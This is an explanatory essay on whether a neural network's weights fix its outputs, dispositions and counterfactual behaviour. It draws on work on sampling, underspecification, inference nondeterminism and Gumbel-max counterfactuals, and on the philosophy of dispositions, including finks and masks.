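# Do a neural network's weights determine its dispositions?

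## What are a network's weights, its dispositions and the counterfactuals about it?

An artificial neural network is a computer system that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number called its weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network does some task well. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is in this sense a very long list of fixed numbers.

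People nevertheless make claims about such models that go beyond what the models have done, such as that a model would refuse a certain request, or that it could write working malware if asked in the right way. Philosophers use the word *disposition* for a property of responding in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. The question is whether a network's weights alone make such claims true or false and, if not, which other facts are needed.

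### From weights to words

Each unit, or neuron, in a network multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection and adds up the results. It then applies a simple function (the activation function) to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). One complete run from input to output is a *forward pass*. The network's *architecture* is how many layers it has and which units connect to which. The architecture and weights together determine which output the network gives for each input.

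A neuron with two inputs might have weights of 2 and −1 and an activation function that replaces negative sums with 0 and leaves other sums unchanged. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 2×3 − 1×1 = 5, so the neuron outputs 5. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2×1 − 1×4 = −2, so it outputs 0. It would be true that inputs of 1 and 4 produce 0 even if nobody had ever done the calculation. A full network does the same kind of arithmetic on a much larger scale, so its weights can seem to determine everything it would do.

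A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At its core, as Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, set it out, is a function that takes a list of tokens and returns one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are not yet text. A further step converts them into chances, usually by the softmax formula, in which *z* is a token's score and *T* is a setting that engineers call the temperature:

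chance of token *i* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

A *sampling* rule then picks a token, and the system adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and has just received "To be or not to".

| Next token | Score | Chance at temperature 1 | Chance at temperature 0.5 | Chance if the rule always takes the top score |
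|---|---|---|---|---|
| be | 2 | 67% | 87% | 100% |
| have | 1 | 24% | 12% | 0% |
| sing | 0 | 9% | 2% | 0% |

The same weights produce the same scores in every column, but the model would write "sing" about once in eleven tries at temperature 1 and never under the top-score rule.

The weights and the architecture do not produce text by themselves. A tokenizer must cut the user's words into tokens, and something must choose among the scores. Commercial products also add hidden instructions before the user's first message, filters on inputs and outputs, and tools that the model can call. Everything besides the weights and architecture that affects the output belongs to the *background conditions*. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function alone and count all the rest, even the tokenizer, as background. They admit that this is largely a convention. They think a good convention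 picks out what stays the same across all the evaluations of a model, and evaluators do vary the rest. Background conditions can matter a great deal. For example, Harding and Sharadin cite work in which a different way of cutting the input into tokens markedly improved language models' performance on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles.

Training usually has more than one stage. In *pretraining*, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as questions with helpful answers and, later, replies that people have ranked. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so if a model is just its weights and architecture, the fine-tuned model is strictly speaking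 a different model, and its behavior is not automatically evidence about the earlier one.

### The fragile glass

Philosophers have developed most of their vocabulary for dispositions using glass as the example. In *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, McKitrick (1999) calls the glass's fragility the disposition and its shattering the *manifestation*. Striking the glass provides the circumstances for the manifestation, more commonly called the *stimulus*. The properties that cause the glass to shatter when struck, presumably something about its microscopic structure, are the *basis* of its fragility.

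According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing about an object's actual behaviour ever seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. Two objects with identical histories can differ in what they would do. This kind of difference is odd, and much of the philosophical literature is an attempt to make it less so. It is normal for language models. Two models might have given word-for-word the same answers to every prompt so far and still answer the next one differently.

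Ordinary words for dispositions tend to leave out the stimulus. "Fragile" does not specify a blow, a twist or a shake, so philosophers distinguish it from fuller descriptions such as "disposed to break when struck". "Honest", "safe" and "toxic" also leave out the stimulus when people apply them to models. "Toxic" might mean many things, including "disposed to insult the user when the user asks for an insult, at temperature 1, with no hidden instructions". That fuller description is clumsy, but someone could check whether it is true of a model.

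On one widely used definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, the basis of a disposition is the property that, together with the stimulus, is causally sufficient for the manifestation. If the disposition is a matter of chance, the basis has to be sufficient for the relevant chance. This fits a language model with random sampling well, because given the prompt and the background conditions, the weights need only be sufficient for "sing" to have a 9% chance of appearing, not for it to appear. Naming the entire list of weights as the basis of everything the model does would be trivial. The more interesting claim is that different features of the weights are the bases of different dispositions. A network differs from a glass in that anyone who has the file can read every weight exactly and may still have no idea which weights matter for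 which dispositions.

### What would have happened

A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would happen if something false were true, such as "if I had dropped this glass, it would have broken." Nobody can check this by looking at what happened, since nobody dropped the glass. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the best-known account of what makes such statements true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) presents it, the statement about the glass is true if the glass breaks in all the possible situations where it is dropped and everything else is as close as possible to how things actually are. Situations in which bubble wrap suddenly appears around the glass are possible but too far-fetched to count.

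The account explains why adding a detail to the "if" part of a counterfactual can turn a true statement into a false one. If I had struck this match, it would have lit, but if I had struck it in a room without oxygen, it would not have. Both statements can be true because the closest situations in which I strike the match have oxygen in them. Similarly, it can be true of a chatbot that turns down rude requests that it would have declined if the user had asked for an insult, but would have written one if the user had asked for it as a line for the villain in a play. People who disagree about what a model "would do" are sometimes just imagining different prompts.

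The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a difficulty in 1947. The claim about the match assumes that there is oxygen, that the match is dry, that the wind is low, and so on without any obvious end, so we have to decide which facts to hold fixed while imagining the "if" part. For a network, the natural choice is to change only the prompt and keep the weights, the architecture and the background conditions fixed. Other claims require a different choice. Someone who says that a model would explain how to make a poison if its developer removed a filter is changing a background condition. Someone who says that it would do so after a little fine-tuning is changing the weights, and so, on Harding and Sharadin's way of counting, is describing what a different model would do.

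If nobody ever flips a fair coin, it still seems right to say that it would have had a 50% chance of landing heads if flipped, and wrong to insist that it would have landed heads. The same applies to a model that samples at random. At temperature 1, "it would have written 'be'" is too strong, while "it would have had a 67% chance of writing 'be'" may be exactly right.

Dispositions and counterfactuals are closely related. The simplest theory equates them, so that an object is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. This usually works for glasses, but philosophers have found cases where something interferes and the object has the disposition although the counterfactual is false, or the reverse.

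### Behaviour, propensity and capability

Suppose a chatbot has answered a million messages without insulting anyone. That record is its actual behaviour. A *propensity* is how often a model does something under given conditions. For example, when a user asks outright for a cruel remark about a neighbour's singing, the chatbot might write one in about one reply out of a thousand and otherwise decline. If it reliably produces a sharp insult when a playwright wants one for a villain, it has the *capability* to write insults, whatever it usually does. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do.

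The record of a model's messages is a poor guide to both its dispositions and its capabilities. If none of the million messages contained a request for an insult, we can't learn from them how the model would reply to one. Even if the model had a one in a thousand chance of replying to each request with an insult, there would be about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of seeing no insults in a thousand requests. Seeing one insult also doesn't prove much about what the model is capable of. The softmax formula gives every token a chance above zero, so unrestricted sampling could in principle produce any sentence, and nobody would credit a model with every skill that a lucky string of tokens might imitate. Being able to do something therefore takes more than the output being possible, but how much more is disputed.

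*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models capabilities and propensities with different curves. It starts from the standard model of capability, in which the chance of success on a task rises steadily with the gap between the system's ability and the task's difficulty. Because a propensity can be too strong or too weak, the paper replaces this with a curve that is high inside a band of suitable values and low on both sides. Its example is a system with a preference for red that must choose the pot with more money in it. With $100 in the red pot and $101 in the blue, even a slight preference for red leads the system to the wrong pot, though it may be perfectly able to compare the two sums. With $200 in the blue pot, it takes a much stronger preference to cause the same mistake.

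They tried this on six families of language models, using prompts to push each model towards either end of a scale, such as from seeking risks to avoiding them. The propensities they estimated on one set of tasks helped to predict behaviour on others, and using capabilities and propensities together gave better predictions than using either alone. The prompts shifted the propensities without changing the weights, so a figure for how risk-averse a model is means little without the conditions under which it was measured.

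These questions matter when a developer decides whether to release a model, because the developer can test only a sample of prompts but is responsible for how the model responds to everyone else's. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt it. The European Union's code of practice has AI developers examine propensities as well as capabilities, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

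### Four questions that people run together

"Do the weights determine what the model is disposed to do?" sounds like one question. It contains at least four:

1. Do the weights fix the outputs, including the outputs for inputs that the network has never received?
2. Do the outputs, actual and possible, fix the network's dispositions and capabilities?
3. Do the weights or the outputs fix the right description of the network's inner workings?
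4. Can anyone find the answers out?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose that the weights, with every background condition specified, fix the chance of every possible reply to every possible prompt, and that all these chances are listed in a table. If a chatbot insults people in one reply out of a thousand, the table would include that rate. But we could not tell from the table whether that rate is enough to make the chatbot "disposed to insult people", or whether its politeness belongs to the model or to an instruction that the developer placed before every conversation. To decide, we need a view about what dispositions are, and we may also have to examine their basis.

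The table also would not show how the network arrives at its replies. Millière and Buckner cite the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a giant database of all possible exchanges. A machine that worked out its answers could give the same replies. Opening Block's machine would expose the database, but opening a network exposes its weights, and people looking at the same weights may still disagree about whether they amount to a lookup, a rule of thumb or a proper method. Knowing how the weights came about does not settle the question either. Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer that a model does nothing but predict tokens from the fact that its pretraining rewarded predicting them. This inference mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does.

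A fact can be *determinate*, meaning that it has a definite answer, even if no one can find it out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of exactly one hundred tokens, and no one will ever run more than a tiny fraction of them. But our inability to complete the table is no reason to think that its empty cells have no right entries. The neuron with weights 2 and −1 also had an answer for inputs that nobody had tried.

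## Do the weights settle what a network would output on inputs it has never received?

A trained network's weights and architecture specify which function it computes, and therefore what it would output on inputs it has never received. The training examples alone do not settle this, because infinitely many functions fit any finite list of examples, and the trained network is only one of them.

Two very small networks make the difference clear. Both use an activation function that engineers call ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Each network takes a single number *x*:

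*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*)

*g*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(*x* − 1)

Suppose the training data contain only two examples, in which an input of 0 should give 0 and an input of 1 should give 1. Both networks get both examples exactly right.

| Input | Output of *f* | Output of *g* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 |

The trained network's output for 2 can be worked out from its weights, but not from the training data alone. The two networks can even share an architecture. Both can compute ReLU(*x*) + *c* · ReLU(*x* − 1), using one neuron for each ReLU and a weight *c* on the second neuron's output. Setting *c* to 0 gives *f*, and setting it to 1 gives *g*. Every other value of *c* fits the training data too, and the output for 2 is always 2 + *c*, so the data are compatible with any output for 2.

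As with the single neuron earlier, none of this depends on anyone running the network. Whether the weights also determine which rule the network follows is a separate question from what it outputs. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this puzzle about rules with an invented operation called "quus".

### Networks that agree in training and differ elsewhere

The same thing happens in networks that people use in practice. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same pretrained weights and training examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small classifier added on top of BERT.

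On new questions of the same type as the training examples, the copies behaved almost identically. Each scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two agreed on 93.1% of the questions on average. The researchers then tested them on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The copies' accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would have scored 50%. A copy that answers "it follows" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first will get every one of these pairs wrong. This shortcut does no harm on most of the ordinary questions, so the ordinary score does not reveal it.

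Each copy's answers to the swapped sentences were already fixed when its training ended. McCoy and colleagues published the weights of all 100 copies, so anyone can check this by running them again. Later work found that the difference in behavior also showed up in the weights. The possible settings of the weights can be pictured as points in a landscape, where the height of each point is the network's error at that setting. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that handled such sentences relatively well and those that failed lay in separate valleys of this landscape.

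D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many networks that do equally well on new examples of the kind used in training. They distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which relying on the wrong feature improves performance on the training data. For example, one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious patches, and we would expect any network trained on those pictures to do the same. With underspecification, networks trained on the same data by the same procedure rely on different features, and the ordinary test score does not show which features a given network relies on.

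To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. They then gave the networks specially designed "stress tests". They found it in every application they tried, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

These networks are small and old by today's standards, and the spread among copies of a current large model might be narrower or wider. The argument about weights holds even if the spread is narrow. It requires only that networks with the same training data and test score can have different weights, and that those weights give different outputs on some other inputs. Someone who knows exactly how a developer trained a model and how well it scored may still not know what it would do with an unusual prompt,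 because that depends on which weights the training produced.

### Different outputs from the same weights

In theory, the weights and the architecture determine exactly one set of scores for each list of tokens. If the sampling rule always takes the token with the top score (engineers call this temperature 0), the same input should produce the same reply every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

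*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, measured how much a model's replies to the same prompt can vary. The researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in a sentence about where Feynman was born, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

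The trouble starts with how computers add. They keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of the additions can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, rounding removes 0.1 because it is too small next to 10²⁰. A forward pass includes an enormous number of additions, and doing them in a slightly different order gives slightly different scores. When two tokens are almost tied for the top score, that difference is enough to swap them. The model then continues a different text, and the replies drift further apart.

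The order of the additions changes from one run to the next because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. The model's reply to one user's question about Feynman can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. When researchers at Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that the order no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. Many engineers had blamed the chip, whose many cores work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. The lab argues that this is mostly wrong, because a language model's forward pass normally contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

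The fix slows models down: in a test with a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the same routines and reduced the average slowdown to about 34%.

The difference between "Queens, New York" and "New York City" is harmless because both are correct, but other differences are not. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of chips or the chip version can significantly change a model's replies. The problem is worst for models that write long chains of reasoning, where a small rounding difference near the start can change the later reasoning and the accuracy of the final answer. Lowering the precision of the arithmetic,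 which saves memory and time, can also change how a model behaves.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it produce answers and adjusting its weights to make the successful ones more likely. Usually one program generates the answers and another calculates the adjustments. Both use the same weights, but their arithmetic differs slightly. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, the model's performance collapsed partway through training when this mismatch was left uncorrected. Training went smoothly when the researchers corrected for the mismatch or made the two programs' arithmetic identical.

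The weights settle what the network would output in exact arithmetic, where either "Queens" or "New York" would still come out on top, if only by a tiny margin. But nobody runs the model in exact arithmetic, so a claim about what the working system would write has to include the chips, the software and the batch size. With those included, the answer is definite again. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a server that received exactly the same set of requests would give exactly the same replies, so nothing in the Feynman experiment was a matter of chance. The question "what would it have told me at noon?" was incomplete, in the way that a claim about striking a match is incomplete if it ignores the oxygen. A chatbot user can't complete the question, because he can't know how busy the server would have been.

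### What counts as the model

Harding and Sharadin anticipate this sort of trouble by leaving hardware out of their definition of a model. One of the two choices in that definition is how abstractly to describe a model. They describe it as a function, not as a program or a machine that carries the function out, because people's claims about models rarely depend on the machine. For example, people say that GPT-4 can pass an exam without specifying which chips it runs on. Harding and Sharadin accept that a particular machine always does the calculating, and that someone could make claims about that machine instead.

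The other choice is what to count as part of the model. They leave out the sampling rule, and compare the model to a man called Kevin who is trying to tell real Ming vases from forgeries. How well he does will depend on the lighting, how long he can look and whether he may pick the vases up, but these are background conditions rather than parts of Kevin. Leaving the sampling rule out also suits researchers who read the model's probabilities directly instead of its text, as evaluators increasingly do.

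Developers train a model with the same tokenizer throughout, and Harding and Sharadin admit that leaving the tokenizer out may seem strange. It does affect what users see. A network's outputs are scores for numbered positions in a vocabulary list. If someone swapped the entries for "yes" and "no" in that list, the weights and scores would stay the same, but a chatbot that had been about to answer "yes" would answer "no".

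Harding and Sharadin's "fixed point" test counts whatever stays the same in every evaluation as part of the model. They also apply it to larger systems, and think it makes sense to call a complicated chain of calls to a language model a new model. If a company never let anyone test its chatbot without a certain filter, the filter would seem to become part of the model, and would stop being part of it once an outside evaluator got access without the filter. This oddity is tolerable if the model's boundary is only a convention.

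What the weights settle depends on what "the network" means, so an argument needs to keep to one meaning throughout. If "the network" means the core function, the weights and architecture settle its scores for every input the function accepts. Most current models accept only lists of tokens up to some maximum length. The function has no output for a longer list, and the surrounding software either cuts the text or returns an error. If "the network" means the chatbot on a company's website, the weights settle much less. The argument "The weights are fixed, so what the chatbot would say is fixed" switches from the first meaning to the second.

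### The same occasion, a different prompt

Suppose every background condition is fixed, including batch size, but the model samples at random, as most chatbots do. The weights and conditions then determine every entry in the table of chances, even for replies so rare that tests are unlikely to find them. But one kind of question can't be answered even from the complete table.

A man asks a chatbot whether he should lend money to his brother (prompt *x*), and the chance that it answers "yes" is 0.6. If he had added that his brother has never paid anyone back (prompt *x*′), the chance would have been 0.3. He sent *x*, and the chatbot said yes. Would it still have said yes if he had sent *x*′?

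Putting the chance that it would at 30% assumes that the random draw for *x*′ is independent of the draw that actually took place, but the question was about what would have happened on that same occasion. The sampler is like a drum of 100 numbered tickets. For prompt *x*, tickets 1 to 60 mean "yes" and the rest mean "no". For prompt *x*′, 30 tickets must mean "yes", but the table of chances does not specify which 30. Because the chatbot said yes, we know that the sampler drew a ticket from 1 to 60.

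| How the sampler would handle *x*′ | Chance that it would still have said "yes" |
|---|---|
| Same ticket; tickets 1–30 mean "yes" | 30/60 = 0.5 |
| Same ticket; tickets 61–90 mean "yes" | 0/60 = 0 |
| A fresh ticket from the full drum | 30/100 = 0.3 |

Other choices of tickets give other values between 0 and 0.5. The value can't exceed 0.5 because at most 30 of the 60 tickets that could have come up can mean "yes" for *x*′. In every row, the chatbot answers *x*′ with "yes" 30% of the time in the long run. So the weights, which fix the 0.6 and the 0.3, do not determine which row applies. Asking the chatbot both questions a million times each would not show which row applies either, since the chatbot ordinarily uses each ticket for only one prompt.

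Computers usually use a random number generator instead of a drum of tickets. The generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, and SGLang now lets users set the seed for each request. We could therefore start again from the same seed, put *x*′ to the chatbot, and get a definite answer. But the answer would depend on how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens, which is a background condition, and on our decision to keep the seed fixed, which is a decision about what "the same occasion" means.

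What a network would output on an input it has never received can depend on something as trivial as the order of a list. Oberst and Sontag (2019) give an example with four possible outcomes in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*.

| Outcome | Original chance | Chance after a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |

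A common way to sample is to lay the outcomes end to end along a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and then pick a random point. Suppose the outcomes are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and outcome 2 happened, so the point was between 0.25 and 0.5. After the change, outcome 1 has no length, outcome 2 covers 0 to 0.25, and outcome 3 covers the stretch containing the point, so outcome 3 would have happened. With a sampler that uses the order 1, 2, 4, 3, outcome 4 would have happened instead. Both samplers give each outcome the same probability, before and after the change, but they differ in which outcome would have happened.

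### Keeping the noise fixed

Oberst and Sontag thought that one of these two answers was worse than the other. The change made outcome 3 less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before, so it is strange to conclude that the change would have turned a 2 into a 3. They ruled this out with a condition called *counterfactual stability*, which says roughly that a different outcome could have occurred only if the change multiplied its chance by a larger factor than it multiplied the chance of the outcome that did occur. They were interested in medicine, where one might want to know whether a patient who died would have lived under a different treatment policy.

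They also described a sampler that meets the condition, using a piece of mathematics called the *Gumbel-max trick*. The sampler draws a separate random number for each token, adds it to the token's score and takes the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the token *i* with the largest *zᵢ* + *Uᵢ*

Here *zᵢ* is again the score, and *Uᵢ* is random noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a number no greater than *u* is exp(−exp(−*u*)). With this distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability that the softmax formula gives it at temperature 1. All the randomness is now in the noise, so the scores and the noise together determine which token is chosen.

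If we add noise of 0.1, 1.5 and 0.3 to the earlier scores of 2 for "be", 1 for "have" and 0 for "sing", the totals are 2.1, 2.5 and 0.3, so the model writes "have". To find what it would have written after another prompt, we keep the same noise and change the scores. If the other prompt gives scores of 2, 0 and 1, the totals are 2.1, 1.5 and 1.3, and the model would have written "be".

With only two possible answers, the Gumbel-max sampler always gives the top of the range, so the chatbot would have had a 0.5 chance of still telling the man to lend his brother the money. With more answers, the sampler can give a lower chance. If the other 40% under *x* is all "no", while the other 70% under *x*′ is almost all "ask your wife", the chance of "yes" is about 0.42. This is still above 0.3, and *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that counterfactuals of this kind always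 raise the probability of the token that the model actually produced.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built this sampler into two open models. Their program records the state of the random number generator at every token so it can recreate the noise later. Reusing the seed is not enough if the model restarts from the middle of a reply, because the input then has a different number of tokens. In one example, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds the Golden Isle and loses everyone she loves. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and let the model continue. With fresh noise, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original noise, it matched the original word for word for a while, but the new name had shifted the probabilities enough to change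 the plot. Maeve wished for her lost love to return, and the story ended happily. In a larger test on 2,000 prompts, replies with the original noise were also more similar to the first reply than those with fresh noise.

They also had the model invent people for a census. The men and women it invented had exactly the same median income. But when the researchers changed a person's sex and kept the same noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or went down, and most women's stayed the same or went up. The claim that a particular man would have earned less as a woman depends on the Gumbel noise, but the overall shift does not, since one could also find it by changing the sex and sampling afresh many times.

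Often nobody recorded the noise, and only the text survives. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) draw random noise for each token that, when added to the model's scores, gives the token that appeared the highest total. They then reuse that noise in an altered model. In one experiment they edited the weights of GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then generated the edited model's versions of 75 sentences in which the original model had put the museum in Paris. Only 54.6% of the new versions mentioned Rome. The edit also changed details other than the location. In one sentence, a Louvre that Bernard le Gendre had established in Paris in 1308 became one that Pope Hadrian had established in Rome in 1108.

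All these results rest on an assumption about how the random draws are linked. Oberst and Sontag say that such assumptions "cannot be tested by data". Ravfogel and colleagues explain why with a distinction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who separates what we observe, what happens when we intervene, and what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. Two samplers can match on everything we observe and on the results of every intervention but still differ on the past case, as the two orderings of outcomes 3 and 4 did. Ordinary output cannot reveal the link, but an engineer with access to the sampler can read its code or run it twice from the same state. If the code lays the tokens along a line, the Gumbel-max answer does not describe what that machine would have done.

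Ravfogel and colleagues offer a reason to prefer Gumbel noise. The psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested in 1927 that people choose between options by adding random noise to the value of each and comparing the results. If a sampler works this way, with independent noise from the same distribution for every token, and its choices must match the softmax formula for more than two tokens, then a theorem shows that the noise must be Gumbel. That is a good argument for choosing Gumbel over other kinds of noise, but it does not show that the sampler adds noise to scores at all. Ravfogel and colleagues describe that assumption as an appeal to precedent.

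Counterfactual stability also does not single out the Gumbel-max sampler, because other samplers satisfy it too. Chatzi and colleagues report that Haugh and Singal criticize stability further, arguing that whether it is a reasonable requirement depends on the application, and that it sometimes allows counterfactuals it was meant to exclude. The stability guarantee can also fail when the sampler is restricted to the most likely tokens, as many samplers are in practice.

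### Must one of the two answers be true?

Suppose the sampler gets its random numbers from a genuinely random physical process, and nothing links the draw for one prompt to the draw for another. Is it then true that the chatbot would have said yes to *x*′? Is it true that it would not have?

Stalnaker and Lewis disagreed about cases like this. Stalnaker's theory always selects a single closest situation, while Lewis allowed ties. The standard example uses the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian? A situation in which both are Italian seems no closer to the actual one than a situation in which both are French. Lewis concluded that "Bizet would have been Italian" and "Bizet would not have been Italian" are both false. Stalnaker kept *conditional excluded middle*, the principle that either "if A, then B would have happened"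 or "if A, then B would not have happened" must be true. He thought that when nothing about the world breaks the tie, it is indeterminate which of the two is true, but still true that one of them is.

On Lewis's view, "it would have said yes" and "it would not have said yes" are both false of the chatbot, but it is true that it would have had a 30% chance of saying yes. On Stalnaker's view, it either would or would not have said yes, but there is no fact about which.

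Ordinary speech gives some support to both views. People say "it probably would have said no", which makes very little sense if "it would have said no" is certainly false, as Lewis's view implies. On the other hand, "it might have said yes" sounds like a flat contradiction of "it would have said no", and if there was a 30% chance of "yes", it certainly seems that the network might have said yes. Stalnaker replied that "might" here often expresses only the speaker's uncertainty.

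The Gumbel-max sampler fits Stalnaker's picture. For each complete setting of the noise, there is exactly one thing the model would have said, and the 0.5 is the chance that the actual noise was a setting that leads to "yes". Lewis could accept the same verdict if a machine really drew those numbers and the closest situations are the ones where they stay the same. The verdict is harder to defend when researchers add the noise afterwards. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), for instance, applies the method to student writing, using a language model in place of the process that produced the text. Students don't choose words by adding Gumbel noise to a list of scores, so the recovered noise is useful for generating similar essays, but there is not much reason to think it reveals what the student would have written.

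We can make most claims about a model's dispositions without taking sides. To say that the chatbot tends to advise against lending to people who never repay, we need only the 0.3, which we can get from the weights and background conditions. The link between the draws matters when someone asks about a particular conversation, such as whether the man would have kept his money if he had been more honest about his brother.

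## When does a network have a disposition that it never shows?

The simplest theory of dispositions, which equates them with counterfactuals, implies that a model's chances of giving each possible reply settle what it is disposed to do. Philosophers call this theory the *simple conditional analysis*:

An object is disposed to do M under stimulus S if and only if it would do M if S occurred.

The simple conditional analysis improved on an earlier proposal by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who introduced "soluble" with a rule: if someone puts an object into water, the object is soluble if and only if it dissolves. Carnap's rule doesn't determine whether a sugar lump that never gets wet is soluble, or whether a chatbot that nobody has asked for an insult is disposed to give one. The simple conditional analysis does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman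 and W. V. Quine all endorsed it. Philosophers now widely reject it, as *Lewis' Conditional Analysis of Dispositions Revisited and Revised* (2018) notes, mainly because of two kinds of counterexample, finks and masks.

### Finks, masks and mimics

The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device called an electro-fink. Suppose a wire is "live" if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. The device is attached to a dead wire and instantly makes it live when a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, but it is dead, so it doesn't have the disposition. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire go dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. That wire is disposed to conduct electricity but wouldn't if touched. A *fink* is anything that adds or removes the basis of a disposition just when the stimulus occurs.

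One objection is that a device that took any time to react would let some current through, while one that reacted instantly would be too far-fetched to prove much. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, replies that many dispositions take time to produce their effects, so a fink can interrupt the process partway. An ordinary circuit breaker, for example, lets a little current through but can cut it off before the wire electrocutes someone.

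Nothing in a forward pass changes the weights, so a fink for a network has to come from the software around it. Suppose a server runs a chatbot whose weights dispose it to explain how to make a poison, but loads different weights whenever it detects a question about poisons. The server would replace the original weights before the reply began, so their disposition would not show. The server could also switch weights fifty tokens into the reply, like the circuit breaker. In the opposite case, the chatbot's weights cannot produce Welsh, but the server loads weights fine-tuned on Welsh as soon as a Welsh message arrives. The chatbot would then answer in Welsh, although its original weights have no disposition to do so.

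Harding and Sharadin hold that changing a model's weights produces a different model. If so, the model doesn't gain or lose a disposition here; the chatbot does, where "the chatbot" means one thing that continues to exist through the change.

A *mask* stops a disposition from showing but leaves its basis in place. Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird used the example of a fragile glass in protective packing. If someone struck the glass, the packing would keep it from breaking without changing the glass's structure. Bird calls a mask an "antidote", and *Teleological Dispositions* describes his case of a person who swallows poison and then takes the antidote. The poison is disposed to kill him and has already begun to do so, but he survives because the antidote prevents further damage.

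An output filter does the same to a language model. The model writes the recipe for the poison, and the filter deletes it and sends the user an apology. The weights and scores are the same as they would be without the filter.

Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, points out that a mask need not be completely effective. Bubble wrap might lower a glass's chance of breaking from 100% to 10%, or make it chip where it would have shattered. He therefore proposes that something masks a disposition if it makes the manifestation less likely or less severe. A disposition can also fail to show by chance, without being masked. When a fair coin lands heads, nothing has masked its disposition to land tails. Similarly, if a chatbot writes an insult in one reply out of a thousand, its disposition may be unmasked in the other 999. But a filter that catches nine insults out of ten is a mask even when an insult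 gets through.

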